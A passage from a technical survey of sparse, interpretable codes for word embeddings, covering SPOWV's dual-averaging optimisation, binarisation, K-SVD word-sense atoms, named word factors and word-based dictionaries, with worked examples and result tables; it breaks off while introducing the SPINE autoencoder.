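Murphy and colleagues used a solver that computes each word's code given the current dictionary. Faruqui and colleagues improved the codes and the dictionary through many small gradient steps, which several processor cores can run in parallel. But plain gradient steps rarely produce exact zeros.

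Suppose a weight is 0.25 and does nothing to reduce the error, so its best value is zero. The penalty λ|a| has a slope of +λ for positive weights and −λ for negative ones. At zero the slope is undefined, and a subgradient method may use any value between −λ and +λ. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, each step moves the weight by 0.1 in the direction of zero, so it goes from 0.25 to 0.15 to 0.05, then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05 indefinitely. Smaller steps would narrow the oscillation, but the weight would reach exactly zero only by coincidence.

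*Dual Averaging Methods for Regularized Stochastic Learning and Online Optimization* (Xiao, 2010) explains that rounding small weights to zero at the end of training is unreliable, because people usually stop training long before the weights settle. A weight of 0.05 may be one that should be zero but is still oscillating, or a small weight that belongs in the solution, and rounding sets both to zero.

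Xiao's alternative, regularised dual averaging, keeps the penalty out of the gradient and applies it separately. Faruqui and colleagues combine it with AdaGrad, a scheme that gives each weight its own step size. For each weight, step t goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the reconstruction error alone, ignoring the penalties.
2. Update ḡ, the average of all gradients so far, and G, the sum of their squares.
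3. If |ḡ| ≤ λ, set the weight to exactly zero.
4. Otherwise, set the weight to −sign(ḡ) · (ηt/√G) · (|ḡ| − λ), where η is the learning rate.

With a gradient of −1.5, raising the weight slightly reduces the error at a rate of 1.5 per unit of weight. The penalty rises by λ per unit. Step 3 compares the average rate of error reduction with λ and sets the weight to zero if the average is no greater than λ.

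For example, if the learning rate η is 0.1, the step t is 10, the sum of squared gradients G is 25 and λ = 1, the factor ηt/√G is 0.1 × 10/√25 = 0.2.

| Average gradient | Excess over λ | Weight in method A | Weight in the non-negative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| +1.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | none | 0 | 0 |

The method recomputes the weight at every step from all the gradients so far, not from the weight's previous value, so the weight can reach exactly zero other than by chance. A dimension whose weight is zero can become nonzero again if the average gradient grows.

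Other methods also cut small weights to zero after each gradient step, but they typically use a threshold of λ times the step size. The step size usually falls with the square root of the number of steps, so by step 100 the threshold is a tenth of what it was at the start, while in dual averaging it stays at λ. Xiao compared the methods by training classifiers to recognize handwritten digits, with one weight for each of 784 pixels. After a single pass through about 12,000 images of sixes and sevens, dual averaging had far fewer non-zero weights than plain gradient descent. Its pattern of zeros was close to that of a slow, precise solver that used all the images at once.

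Xiao's convergence proofs apply to convex problems. SPOWV's objective is not convex in the codes and dictionary together, so the proofs do not guarantee that the method finds the best codes. The zeros are still exact because step 3 sets them directly.

### The non-negative variant and a misprint

The non-negative variant differs only in replacing any negative weight from step 4 with zero. In the table above, this changes only the second row.

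The papers are inconsistent about whether the dictionary must be non-negative. Faruqui and colleagues write that they apply the non-negativity constraint only to the codes, but their equation applies it to the dictionary too. Berend repeats both the equation and the statement that the dictionary is unconstrained.

The text must be right, because GloVe and word2vec vectors contain negative numbers, like NNSE's SVD input, and so need atoms with negative entries. With non-negative atoms, the best reconstruction of an input of (0.5, −0.4) would be (0.5, 0). The squared error would be 0.16, or 39% of the input's squared length, and adding more atoms would not reduce it. The best reconstruction of (0.5, −0.1) would also be (0.5, 0), so nothing in the objective would favour different codes for the two words.

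A non-negative dictionary would also make the codes depend again on the embedding's arbitrary axes, because rotating the input vectors changes which of their numbers are negative.

Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, likewise restrict only the weights when the data have mixed signs. An implementation of the variant from the paper should therefore allow negative entries in the atoms.

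### Turning codes into zeros and ones

Traditional features in language software are often yes-or-no statements, such as "this word is a plural noun". Method B produces codes of this kind, in which every value is 0 or 1.

Ideally, one would put this requirement into the objective and search for the dictionary and binary codes with the lowest loss. Faruqui and colleagues count about 100 million binary variables for a vocabulary of 100,000 words, and they judge the problem intractable at this size. It is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Even with a fixed dictionary of 1,000 atoms, a single word has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible codes, and gradient steps can't search them because a value can't move gradually from 0 to 1.

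They therefore compute non-negative codes in the usual way and, as a shortcut, change every non-zero value to 1. A code of (0, 1.2, 0, 0.05) becomes (0, 1, 0, 1).

Binarisation discards all information about the strength of each weight. In NNSE's code for "pear", for example, the fruit dimension had a weight of 0.84 and a dimension with "patties, slices, cubes" had 0.07, but binarisation would make them equal. The method also chooses the dictionary's atoms to work with the original weights and does not adjust them afterwards. The binary codes can therefore reconstruct the input poorly, and the procedure does not measure how poorly. This seems to matter little for classification, since binary codes scored slightly higher on average than method A's codes on Faruqui and colleagues' tasks.

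Binarisation makes the codes harder to interpret. People normally interpret a dimension by looking at the words with the highest values, but in a binary code every active word has the value 1. They have to choose example words by some other ranking, such as word frequency.

Faruqui and colleagues show some word lists from the binary GloVe codes, including "dress, shirt, ivory, shirts, pants" and "1975, 1976, 1968, 1970, 1977, 1969". Each list contains the most frequent words in a cluster, not the top words of a dimension. A standard algorithm, k-means, made the clusters by grouping words with similar codes. The lists look very coherent, which shows that similar words still have similar codes after binarisation, as they do with dense vectors. They are little evidence of whether a single binary dimension is readable.

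Simpler rules make dense vectors discrete without a dictionary, which takes less computation. One replaces each positive number with 1 and each negative number with 0. Another, by Guo and colleagues, replaces numbers above the average positive value with 1, numbers below the average negative value with −1, and the rest with 0. Both rules keep the original 300 dimensions, including their arbitrary axes. They did worse on average than method A in Faruqui and colleagues' comparison.

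### Tuning on 353 word pairs

Faruqui and colleagues chose λ and the code length K separately for each embedding. They tried λ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and K values of 10 and 20 times the input length. Among the combinations that gave codes with at least 90% zeros, they kept the one that did best on WS-353, a set of 353 word pairs that people have rated for similarity. The score is the rank correlation between these ratings and the cosine similarity of the codes. The last column below is calculated from the code length and the share of zeros.

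| Input vectors | Input length | Code length | λ | Zeros | Active dimensions per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 | 3,000 | 1.0 | 91% | 270 |
| Skip-gram | 300 | 3,000 | 0.5 | 92% | 240 |
| Document context | 50 | 500 | 1.0 | 98% | 10 |
| Multilingual | 48 | 960 | 0.1 | 93% | 67 |

Tuning used only WS-353, so it did not inflate the scores on the other seven tasks. But WS-353 is a weak basis for choosing codes that people are supposed to read. Similarity scores depend on the whole code, and a code can put similar words close together without having a single readable dimension, as dense vectors do. The only criterion related to readability is the minimum of 90% zeros, and Faruqui and colleagues do not explain why they chose that figure.

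WS-353 is also small, with only 353 pairs, so a correlation of about 0.6 has a standard error of more than 0.03. Comparing settings on the same pairs is more precise than this suggests, but a small difference could still be due to chance. The ratings partly reflect whether words are related, as "coffee" and "cup" are, and not only whether they have similar meanings, so tuning on WS-353 may favour codes that capture topics.

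The search seems to have been too narrow, because the chosen λ is at the edge of the range for three of the four embeddings, and a value outside it might have done better. GloVe's 91% is only just above the minimum, and weaker penalties may have given better similarity scores but too few zeros. Faruqui and colleagues reused method A's settings for method B, so the best settings for binary codes are unknown.

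The table's average of 10 active dimensions for the document-context codes, which are 98% zeros, is hard to reconcile with another figure in the paper. Faruqui and colleagues report that the codes of three animal words share 102 active dimensions, so each of these words must have at least ten times the average. Either some familiar words have much denser codes than most of the vocabulary, or one of the figures is wrong. People who compute their own codes should check the number of active dimensions for common words separately.

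The software's example command uses λ = 0.5 and a tenfold expansion, the settings for skip-gram. Reproducing the GloVe codes requires changing λ to 1.0.

### Codes as discrete features

Berend used sparse codes for sequence labelling, in which a program labels every word in a sentence. The two tasks were part-of-speech tagging (noun, verb and so on) and named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations).

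Berend started with polyglot, a collection of 64-dimensional word vectors trained on Wikipedia in over 100 languages. He converted them to signed codes with 1,024 dimensions, using the SPAMS software with λ = 0.1 and a fixed limit on the length of the atoms instead of τ. The labelling model then received only the position and sign of each active dimension, which is a signed form of binarisation.

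Slides from Berend's talk on the paper include toy codes that show how this works. The last column applies the rule to them.

| Word | Dense vector | Code | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | (3.2, −1.5) | (0, 1.7, 0, 0, −0.2, 0) | +2, −5 |
| banana | (2.8, −1.6) | (0, 1.1, 0, 0, −0.4, 0) | +2, −5 |
| door | (−1.1, 12.6) | (1.7, 0, −2.1, 0, 0, −0.8) | +1, −3, −6 |
| zebra | (0.8, 0.5) | (0, 0, 1.3, 0, −1.2, 0) | +3, −5 |

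"Apple" and "banana" have identical features, so whatever the model learns about one applies fully to the other. "Zebra" shares one feature with them. "Door" and "zebra" both use the third atom, but with opposite signs, and the model treats +3 and −3 as unrelated features.

The model was a conditional random field, a linear model that scores whole sequences of labels, so it can learn, for example, that a noun often follows an adjective. For each word in a sentence, it used only the features of that word and its two immediate neighbours, not spelling, capital letters or the identity of the word. For comparison, Berend gave the same model the original dense vectors. The tagging figures below are percentages of correct labels, averaged over 12 languages. The entity figures are F1 scores, averaged over English, Spanish and Dutch. F1 combines the share of predicted names that are correct with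 the share of real names found.

| Input vectors | Tagging, dense | Tagging, sparse | Entities, dense | Entities, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot | 91.2 | 94.4 | 71.5 | 77.5 |
| CBOW | 88.3 | 93.7 | 67.3 | 76.8 |
| Skip-gram | 86.9 | 93.6 | 68.3 | 76.3 |
| GloVe | 81.5 | 91.9 | 65.7 | 76.0 |

The sparse features did better every time, and tagging accuracy hardly changed with λ until the codes had more than 99.5% zeros. With every input except GloVe, their average tagging accuracy was also higher than the 93.3% reached with Brown clustering, an older method that assigns each word to one group in a hierarchy. Berend describes sparse coding as a kind of clustering in which a word can belong to several clusters.

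The codes were most useful when there was little labelled text. With only 150 training sentences per language, they reached 84.8%, against 81.1% for standard hand-designed features, including prefixes, suffixes and capitalisation. With 1,500 sentences, both reached about 92%, and with all the data the hand-designed features did better, at 95.7% against 94.4%. This makes sense because the codes come from a much larger body of unlabelled text, so a word missing from the 150 sentences probably shares active dimensions with words that appear in them.

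That advantage disappears if the embedding covers too few of the words in the text. In another test, on 33 collections of labelled text in 29 languages, Berend had to use Modern Greek vectors for Ancient Greek. They covered less than half of the words in the text, and accuracy on one of the two Ancient Greek collections was 70%, compared with 84% for a model that used only the identity of the words.

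The same study compared method A's objective with Berend's own, using settings that gave about 95% zeros, and found a difference of only 0.18 points in tagging accuracy. This sparsity required λ = 0.5 for method A's objective but 0.05 for Berend's, so values of λ are not interchangeable between the two. The non-negative variant scored 0.7 points below method A. Part of this gap may arise because a signed dimension can supply two different features and a non-negative dimension only one.

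Sparsity itself may not have produced the gains over dense vectors. The dense model had 64 numbers per word, and because it was linear, each number could only raise or lower a label's score in proportion to its value. The sparse model had up to 2,048 yes-or-no features per word, each with its own weight for every label. A neural network can combine dense numbers in more complicated ways, so it might gain less from sparse vectors. Berend did not compare the two kinds of vector in a neural network or test whether people could interpret the 1,024 dimensions.

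*Arabic Named Entity Recognition using Word Representations* (2018) reports much less success with SPOWV. El bazi and Laachfoubi also used a conditional random field, but they added the codes to a model that already used the word, its part of speech, and its prefixes and suffixes. They expanded the vectors from 50 to 500 dimensions and kept the numerical values of the codes. Each range below covers results for skip-gram, CBOW and GloVe vectors.

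| Features | F1 |
|---|---|
| Basic features only | 55.45 |
| With dense vectors | 56.18–56.41 |
| With signed codes | 55.26–55.51 |
| With non-negative codes | 55.51–55.79 |
| With Brown clusters | 62.45 |

(El bazi and Laachfoubi label the non-negative codes "NNSE", but they are SPOWV's non-negative variant, not the method of Murphy and colleagues.)

El bazi and Laachfoubi suggest that sparse codes may not suit a language with as many word forms as Arabic. That can't be the whole explanation, because Brown clusters also treat words as indivisible units and raised the score by 7 points. Using numerical values instead of positions and signs may also have contributed. However, the two simple rules for making dense vectors discrete also raised the score by at most 1.5 points, so discrete features are not enough by themselves. The test text had only about 10,000 words, so differences of a few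 tenths of a point are meaningless, but it is large enough to show that SPOWV codes do not automatically improve a model that already has good features.

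## Dictionaries of word senses and dictionaries made of words

SPOWV's codes for GloVe vectors have about 270 active dimensions per word, far more than anyone would read. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, allowed each word at most five atoms, hoping that each would correspond to one of the word's senses. Other researchers have tried to make codes readable by naming every atom, either after its top words or by using the vectors of ordinary words as atoms.

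### At most five atoms per word

Arora and colleagues look for the dictionary D and the codes a that minimise the reconstruction error

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − Daᵢ‖²

subject to at most k non-zero weights in each code aᵢ, and ‖dⱼ‖ = 1 for every atom dⱼ.

With k = 5 and about 2,000 atoms, the codes have at least 99.75% zeros. No penalty shrinks the weights, and the user sets the number of active dimensions directly instead of trying values of λ. The drawback is that every word has the same limit, however many senses it has.

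Finding the best code for a single word would mean comparing about 265 trillion sets of five atoms. Arora and colleagues therefore use K-SVD, an approximate algorithm that Aharon and colleagues published in 2006. It starts with a rough dictionary and alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the dictionary fixed and code each word, usually with a greedy search. Pick the atom with the largest dot product with the input, ignoring the sign, and work out the remainder. Then pick the atom that best matches the remainder, refit all the weights, and continue until the code has k atoms.
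2. Update the atoms one at a time. For each atom, take the words that use it and subtract the contributions of their other atoms. Use SVD to find the single direction that best fits what is left. This direction becomes the new atom, and the same calculation gives the words their new weights on it.

Suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the input is (2, 3). The dot products are 2, 3 and 3.6, so step 1 picks the third atom with a weight of 3.6. This rebuilds (2.16, 2.88) and leaves a remainder of (−0.16, 0.12). If k is 2, the first atom comes next, and refitting gives weights of 3.75 for the third atom and −0.25 for the first. The code now rebuilds the input exactly, but it has a negative weight, which K-SVD allows.

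For step 2, suppose two words use an atom, and subtracting the contributions of their other atoms leaves (2, 1) and (1, 2). The best common direction is (0.71, 0.71), and each word gets a weight of 2.12 on it. The update includes only words that already use the atom, so the other words' weights on it stay at zero.

Arora and colleagues chose k = 5 by experiment. The atoms in a code tend to point in different directions, so the squares of the weights add up to roughly the squared length of the word vector. Allowing more atoms per code therefore adds small weights that are hard to tell from noise. To choose the dictionary size, they ran K-SVD from several random starts. The resulting dictionaries overlapped so much that merging them and removing duplicates still left about 2,000 atoms. They discarded around 100 atoms that either appeared in the codes of a very large number of words or had no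 words close to them.

### From a model of text to a sum of senses

The case for reading atoms as senses starts with a simplified model of how text comes about. For each short window of text, the model draws a random vector c, called the discourse vector, which represents what the text is about. It then draws n words independently of one another, with probabilities

Pr(w | c) = exp(c · v_w) / Z_c

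where v_w is the vector of word w and Z_c makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the dot product with c is 2 higher for "jacket" than for "molecule", "jacket" is about 7.4 times as likely to appear. Word order and grammar have no role in the model.

A further assumption is that Z_c depends almost entirely on the length of c and hardly at all on its direction. This is roughly true if the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions. Arora and colleagues can then work out which discourse vector to expect in two situations. If we know one word in the window, the expected discourse vector is a linear function of that word's vector. If we know the whole window, it is a linear function of the sum of the vectors in it. Averaging the second result over all windows that contain w must give the first, so

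v_w ≈ A · u_w

where u_w is the average vector of the text around w, taken over all its occurrences, and A is a matrix that is the same for every word.

The matrix A mainly shrinks the directions associated with very common words such as "with" and "the". To test this step, Arora and colleagues fitted A on two-thirds of the words in a GloVe vocabulary and predicted the vectors of the rest from Wikipedia text. The average cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors, where 1 means the same direction, was about 0.95 with A and 0.58 without it.

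The result for ambiguous words follows from the formula. Suppose "tie" occurs 1,000 times, 600 times as a necktie and 400 times as a drawn match. Its average context is then 0.6 times the average necktie context plus 0.4 times the average match context. Multiplying by A preserves this sum:

v_tie ≈ 0.6 · v_necktie + 0.4 · v_match

Here v_necktie and v_match are the vectors that training would have produced if someone had labelled every occurrence of "tie" with its sense.

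This equation alone does not reveal the senses, because a vector can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways. The last step relies on different words sharing topics. A discourse about clothing makes "tie" in the sense of a necktie likely, along with "shoe" and "jacket". The discourse's vector should therefore have a high dot product with the vectors of all three, so it can stand in for v_necktie. If there are far fewer atoms than words, each atom has to be used for many words, and sparse coding should favour shared directions of this kind, which Arora and colleagues call atoms of discourse. They prove that the weighted sum holds within their model, but they only hope that sparse coding will recover the senses, so that part depends on experiments.

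### The five atoms of "tie"

Arora and colleagues used 300-dimensional vectors trained on 3 billion words of Wikipedia. They interpreted each atom by listing the words whose vectors are closest to it, not the words with the largest weights on it. These are the five atoms for "tie", with a plausible reading of each.

| Nearest words | Sense of "tie" |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat, skirt, sleeved, pants | necktie |
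| season, teams, winning, league, finished, championship | sports fixture |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser, clinching, scoreless, replay | drawn match |
| wires, cables, wiring, electrical, wire, cable | perhaps a fastening |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo, contralto, baritone, coloratura | none |

The first three atoms are convincing, although two of them concern sport. The opera atom is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues say that the last atom or two are often wrong. No atom clearly covers tying a knot, which they themselves give as one of the word's main senses. (Word2Sense, which infers senses from word counts, does find it, with "hitch", "knots" and "rope" among the top words.)

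Most of the fitted weights were positive, even though the method allows negative ones. Arora and colleagues suggest that the topics a word appears in explain its use better than the topics it avoids, which matches the psychological argument for non-negative codes.

In the first version of the paper, Arora and colleagues also applied sparse coding to the atoms, representing each as a combination of at most two of 200 broader atoms. The atom for biochemistry combined the broader atoms for biology and chemistry.

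### Testing the weighted sum and the senses

Labelling the sense of every word in a corpus would be too laborious, so Arora and colleagues created ambiguous words artificially. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a single made-up word throughout the corpus, and trained a vector for each made-up word. With 10 pairs, the trained GloVe vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the weighted sums that the theory predicts. With 30,000 pairs, or about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was 0.77.

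A second test used real words and WordNet, a database that lists the senses of English words with definitions and examples. Arora and colleagues turned the text for each sense into a vector and measured how close the word's own vector was to some combination of these sense vectors. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76 for three kinds of embedding. A random vector would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with a combination of three sense vectors in 300 dimensions, but that baseline is easy to beat because a word's definitions contain related words.

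The size of the weights is less certain. In the first version of their paper, Arora and colleagues merged one pair of words at a time and found that the more frequent word had a weight of about 1, while the rarer word's weight fell only with the logarithm of the frequency ratio. Under the theorem in the final version, the weights are proportional to frequency, so a sense that accounts for 1% of occurrences would have a weight of 0.01, too small to distinguish from noise. The earlier measurements gave rare senses larger weights, which don't fit the later theorem.

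To test the recovered senses, Arora and colleagues designed a "police lineup". They took 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses in total, and students described each sense with eight related words. For example, they described one sense of "bat" as "navigate nocturnal mouse wing cave sonic fly dark". The algorithm receives a word and 20 such descriptions, and has to pick out the ones that describe senses of that word, which number three or four on average. The rest describe senses of other words.

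When the algorithm picked four descriptions, 65% of its picks were correct (precision), and it found 75% of the true senses (recall). Random picks would give about 18% and 20%. Arora and colleagues gave the same test to graduate students in science and engineering at American universities. The algorithm did about as well as the non-native speakers among them, who had learned or used English for 7 to 10 years. GloVe vectors gave slightly lower scores, while using 300-dimensional NNSE codes instead lowered precision by 25 points and recall by 28.

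The lineup doesn't show how much the atoms contribute. The 2,000 atoms cover a much larger number of senses, so they are too coarse to identify a sense alone, and the algorithm also scores each description by its similarity to the word's ordinary vector. In *Geometry of Polysemy*, Mu, Bhat and Viswanath (2017) found that a simple method using only ordinary word2vec vectors did as well as the first version of the algorithm. The methods also tended to get the same items right and wrong. Arora and colleagues later changed their scoring and reported better results than both plain word2vec and the method of Mu and colleagues, but the new score still includes the ordinary word vector. The comparison with non-native speakers therefore applies to atoms and word vectors together.

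Another test, from the SemEval 2010 competition, provides about 40 short texts containing the same ambiguous word, and the algorithm has to group them by sense. Arora and colleagues use the atoms' weights and the surrounding text to estimate which atom is in use, then cluster the results. Mu and colleagues cluster the contexts of each word separately, without a shared dictionary. The test has two scores because V-measure tends to favour many clusters and F-score tends to favour few.

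| Method | Clusters | V-measure | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | 2 | 6.1 | 58.6 |
| Mu and colleagues | 2 | 7.3 | 57.1 |
| Arora and colleagues | 5 | 11.5 | 46.4 |
| Mu and colleagues | 5 | 14.5 | 44.1 |

Neither method is better on both measures. On a test of how similar words are in given sentences, using about 2,000 word pairs, the atoms reached a correlation of 0.652 with human ratings. Ordinary skip-gram vectors reached 0.622 without using the sentences, so the gain from using word senses was small.

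Khodak, Risteski and colleagues (2017), in *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings*, found that adding more atoms does not solve coarseness, because beyond a few thousand the atoms become repetitive. They instead kept the atoms and looked for a small group of words that are close to one another, to the atom and to the ambiguous word. For "fox", this separated the television channel Fox News from the film company 20th Century Fox.

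### Objections to the weighted sum

Mu and colleagues call the linearity hypothesis "fragile". They also merged random words, but they merged up to five at a time and created up to 5,000 new words. The fit got worse quickly as the number of new words grew. Their test is closer to real language than one with a handful of merged pairs, since WordNet lists almost 27,000 ambiguous English words with nearly five senses each on average.

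Their explanation concerns the proof in the first version, which assumed that the merged words never share a context word. That may hold for one random pair, but it fails when most of the vocabulary is ambiguous. The proof in the final version drops this assumption but still compares a word with sense vectors trained while all other vectors stay fixed. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison becomes unreliable when many neighbouring words are also ambiguous. Their figure of 0.77 for 30,000 pairs suggests that the sum gets less accurate without failing completely, but they merged only two words at a time.

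Panigrahi and colleagues overstate this experiment when they cite it as proof that linearity breaks down in real data, because its ambiguous words were artificial. The experiment does weaken the theoretical reason for expecting atoms to match senses. It matters less for the atoms themselves, since a list like "trousers, blouse, waistcoat" is coherent whether or not the theory is right.

Panigrahi and colleagues also object that the weights are hard to interpret because they can be negative or far greater than 1. A negative weight can't be the share of a word's uses that have a given sense. The objection also applies to the SemEval method, which treats weights as probabilities. Large weights are a less serious problem. They arise naturally when a word vector is longer than the atoms, which have length 1, and if all the weights are positive, one can divide them by their total to get shares.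 Panigrahi and colleagues do not say how common negative weights are, and Arora and colleagues say only that most weights are positive.

### Naming factors after their top words

In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) use non-negative sparse coding to avoid negative weights. They turn 300-dimensional vectors into 1,000-dimensional codes and call the dictionary atoms "word factors". They prefer a sparsity penalty to a fixed limit on the number of factors per word, because some words need more factors than others.

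To name a factor, the researchers multiply each word's weight on it by the word's frequency and take the top words that together make up 20% of the total. They then choose a name that fits these words, of which there are usually up to 200. A factor with "mattress, pillow, bed" at the top becomes "bedding", and one with "strongest, funniest, largest" becomes "superlative". They could identify more than 90% of the factors. Some of the rest seemed to collect rare or frequent words regardless of meaning. The figure is based on the researchers' own judgement, and they did not run a blind test of whether other people would choose similar names.

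Once the factors have names, a word can be written as a short sum of them. In GloVe vectors trained on web pages, "apple" consists mainly of "technology", "fruit", "dessert" and "organism". "China" includes "country" and "Chinese", but also "ware", because the embedding has a single vector for "China" the country and "china" the porcelain.

These sums help show what an embedding has learned. The "bedding" factor is prominent in "king" when the vectors come from web pages but absent when they come from Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues suspected that Wikipedia rarely mentions king-size beds, so they checked the counts and found that "king" occurred with words from the "royal" factor over 30 times as often as with "bedding" words. In fastText, "sing" has an unusually strong "present tense" factor, apparently because fastText also learns from parts of words and "sing" ends in "-ing".

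Zhang and colleagues also used the factors to solve analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to what?". The usual method computes queen − king + man and picks the nearest word. Their version accepts a word only if it has a higher weight on the relevant group of factors, here "female", than the words on the other side of the analogy. They grouped the factors because several often have nearly the same meaning.

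| Vectors | Usual method | With factor groups |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 72.7% | 76.6% |
| CBOW | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| fastText | 74.4% | 75.9% |
| GloVe | 72.7% | 78.0% |

The improvement shows that the factors track distinctions such as male and female, but the comparison is uneven. The new rule uses the word categories in each set of questions, such as which words are male, and the usual method does not have this information. Zhang and colleagues also report gains on three new sets of analogies, about ideologies, professions and verbs formed from adjectives, but these sets are a weaker test because the researchers built them with the help of the factors.

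### Using words as atoms

When atoms are learned, someone has to name each one by looking at its top words. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2021) instead uses the vectors of existing words as atoms, so each dimension already has a name, and each code is an equation that describes one word in terms of others.

He started with the 30,000 most frequent words in a set of 300-dimensional fastText vectors. He kept only uncapitalised nouns, verbs and adjectives from a standard English vocabulary, which left about 11,000 candidates. He then picked 3,000 of these one at a time, favouring words that were similar to many others but different from those already in the dictionary.

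In early experiments, every atom mixed grammar with meaning. Templeton therefore added 11 grammatical atoms, such as the average vector of all nouns and the average difference between singular and plural nouns. He made these perpendicular to one another and removed their directions from the 3,000 word atoms. A word's grammatical weights are its dot products with the grammatical atoms, and penalty-based sparse coding represents the rest of its vector with word atoms.

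The stronger of Templeton's two main settings leaves an average of 20 active dimensions per word, about half of them grammatical because the grammatical weights are almost never exactly zero. These are the largest word weights in five codes that he selected at random.

| Word | Largest word weights |
|---|---|
| carbon | 0.79 nitrogen, 0.30 fossil, 0.13 wood, 0.11 global |
| fence | 0.52 wire, 0.43 gates, 0.35 yard, 0.21 shrubs |
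| tornado | 0.72 hurricane, 0.28 typhoon, 0.23 tractor, 0.10 flattened |
| structure | 0.91 structures, 0.17 structuring, 0.03 structural |
| autistic | 0.49 preschool, 0.37 epilepsy, −0.25 papal, 0.22 son |

The equations for "fence" and "tornado" are easy to follow, although they list things found near a fence or a tornado more than they define one. The equation for "structure" is nearly circular, and the one for "autistic" includes a negative weight on "papal", which has no obvious explanation. The equations are even less informative for the 3,000 words in the dictionary, such as "nitrogen", whose equation is just "nitrogen". Apart from grammar, each of these words already has an atom pointing in exactly its direction, so the penalty favours using that atom alone.

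Fixing the atoms in advance gave only slightly higher reconstruction error than learning them, as SPOWV does. Templeton then tested the codes on classifying the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB), classifying questions by answer type (TREC) and solving analogies. For the first two, he added up the codes of the words in each text and trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on the sums. "Rebuilt" means the dense vectors reconstructed from the codes.

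| Vectors | Active dimensions | IMDB | TREC | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 300 | 85.4% | 84.2% | 88% |
| SPOWV | 136 | 85.5% | 84.4% | 65% |
| Word atoms, weak penalty | 127 | 87.5% | 86.2% | 50% |
| Same, rebuilt | 300 | 85.1% | 81.4% | 83% |
| Word atoms, strong penalty | 20 | 86.5% | 84.0% | 20% |
| Same, rebuilt | 300 | 83.0% | 75.8% | 33% |

The codes did better than the dense vectors on IMDB, even though the rebuilt vectors did worse. As with Berend's sparse features, the likely reason is that a linear classifier has far more weights to adjust, here about 3,000 instead of 300. The codes did poorly on analogies. With the weak penalty, the rebuilt vectors still reached 83%, so most of the loss came from comparing the sparse codes directly. With the strong penalty, most of the loss came from reconstruction error. Templeton also warns that two similar dense vectors can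 receive very different codes.

### What a name explains

Templeton tested the names with a word intrusion test that mixed one intruder with a dimension's four top words, so chance accuracy was 20%. For some questions, the judges also saw the dimension's name as a hint.

| Vectors | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 31% | 27–34% |
| SPOWV | 77% | 74–80% |
| Word atoms, no hint | 80% | 77–83% |
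| Word atoms, with hint | 84% | 81–86% |

Choosing words as atoms made little or no difference to how coherent the dimensions were, since 80% is not clearly better than 77%. Showing judges the name added another four points, a small but statistically significant gain (p = 0.04). This gain shows only that the name fits the top words well enough to help people spot an outsider. The judges did not have to say what the dimension meant or predict which other words would be active in it.

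Reading a trained classifier is a more realistic use of the names. Among the largest weights in the IMDB model, those for "dreadful", "horrible" and "dull" were negative and the one for "fabulous" was positive. The first puzzling name was the 24th, "shall", which counted towards a positive review. The reason isn't clear from the name alone, but the dimension's top words were "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby", so it seems to represent formal, old-fashioned language, which may be rare in angry reviews.

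In the TREC model, the largest weight for questions about people was a negative weight on "wonder". Templeton found in the codes that this dimension helped to represent "how" and "why" but not "who". This explains the weight, but the pattern has little to do with wondering, and he thinks it is probably noise.

A dimension's name therefore identifies the word whose vector was used as the atom, but not necessarily what the dimension represents for the rest of the vocabulary. Finding that out still requires listing its top words, as with any other code. If Arora and colleagues are right that an ambiguous word's vector is a mixture of its senses, using that vector as an atom also puts all those senses into one dimension. For example, the code for "carbon" has a small weight on "sink", presumably because of carbon sinks, but the same dimension may also represent kitchen sinks.

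### Describing each word by all the others

Xia and Zhu (2023), in *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation*, use every word in the vocabulary as an atom, but no word may appear in its own code. This rules out equations like "nitrogen = nitrogen". All weights lie between 0 and 1, and a small neural network learns them with penalties that favour sparse codes and push weights towards 0 or 1.

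Xia and Zhu favor a dictionary made of the words themselves mainly because it is the same in every training run. When they trained SPINE twice, the top five dimensions overlapped by only 7%. The weights in their own method could still differ between runs, and they give no overlap figure for it. They also point out that an ordinary sparsity penalty tends to select one word from a group of very similar words more or less arbitrarily, whereas their network is meant to keep the whole group.

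With GloVe input, the codes scored higher than GloVe on question classification (90.3% against 82.8%) and on sorting computer newsgroup posts (80.8% against 71.6%). They scored lower on sorting sports posts (91.5% against 95.3%) and on finding the structure of noun phrases (68.7% against 73.3%).

The evidence that people can read these codes is weaker than Templeton's. Xia and Zhu used an automatic score instead of human judges. It compares the distances among a dimension's top words with their distances to an intruder word. Their codes scored 1.27, against 1.25 for SPINE and 1.12 for SPOWV. The codes are also long. If the vocabulary had 10,000 words and 95% of each code were zeros, each word would be described by about 500 words.

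## Training an autoencoder to produce the codes: SPINE

Subramanian and colleagues trained a neural network, SPINE, that computes a word's code directly from its dense vector. NNSE, SPOWV and K-SVD instead treat the values in each code as unknowns and search for the best ones.

### The network

SPINE is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. It has 300 inputs, one for each number in a GloVe or word2vec vector, then a hidden layer of 1,000 units, then 300 outputs. The activations (output values) of the hidden units are the word's code. The network computes

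z = f(xWₑ + bₑ)

x̃ = zWₒ + bₒ

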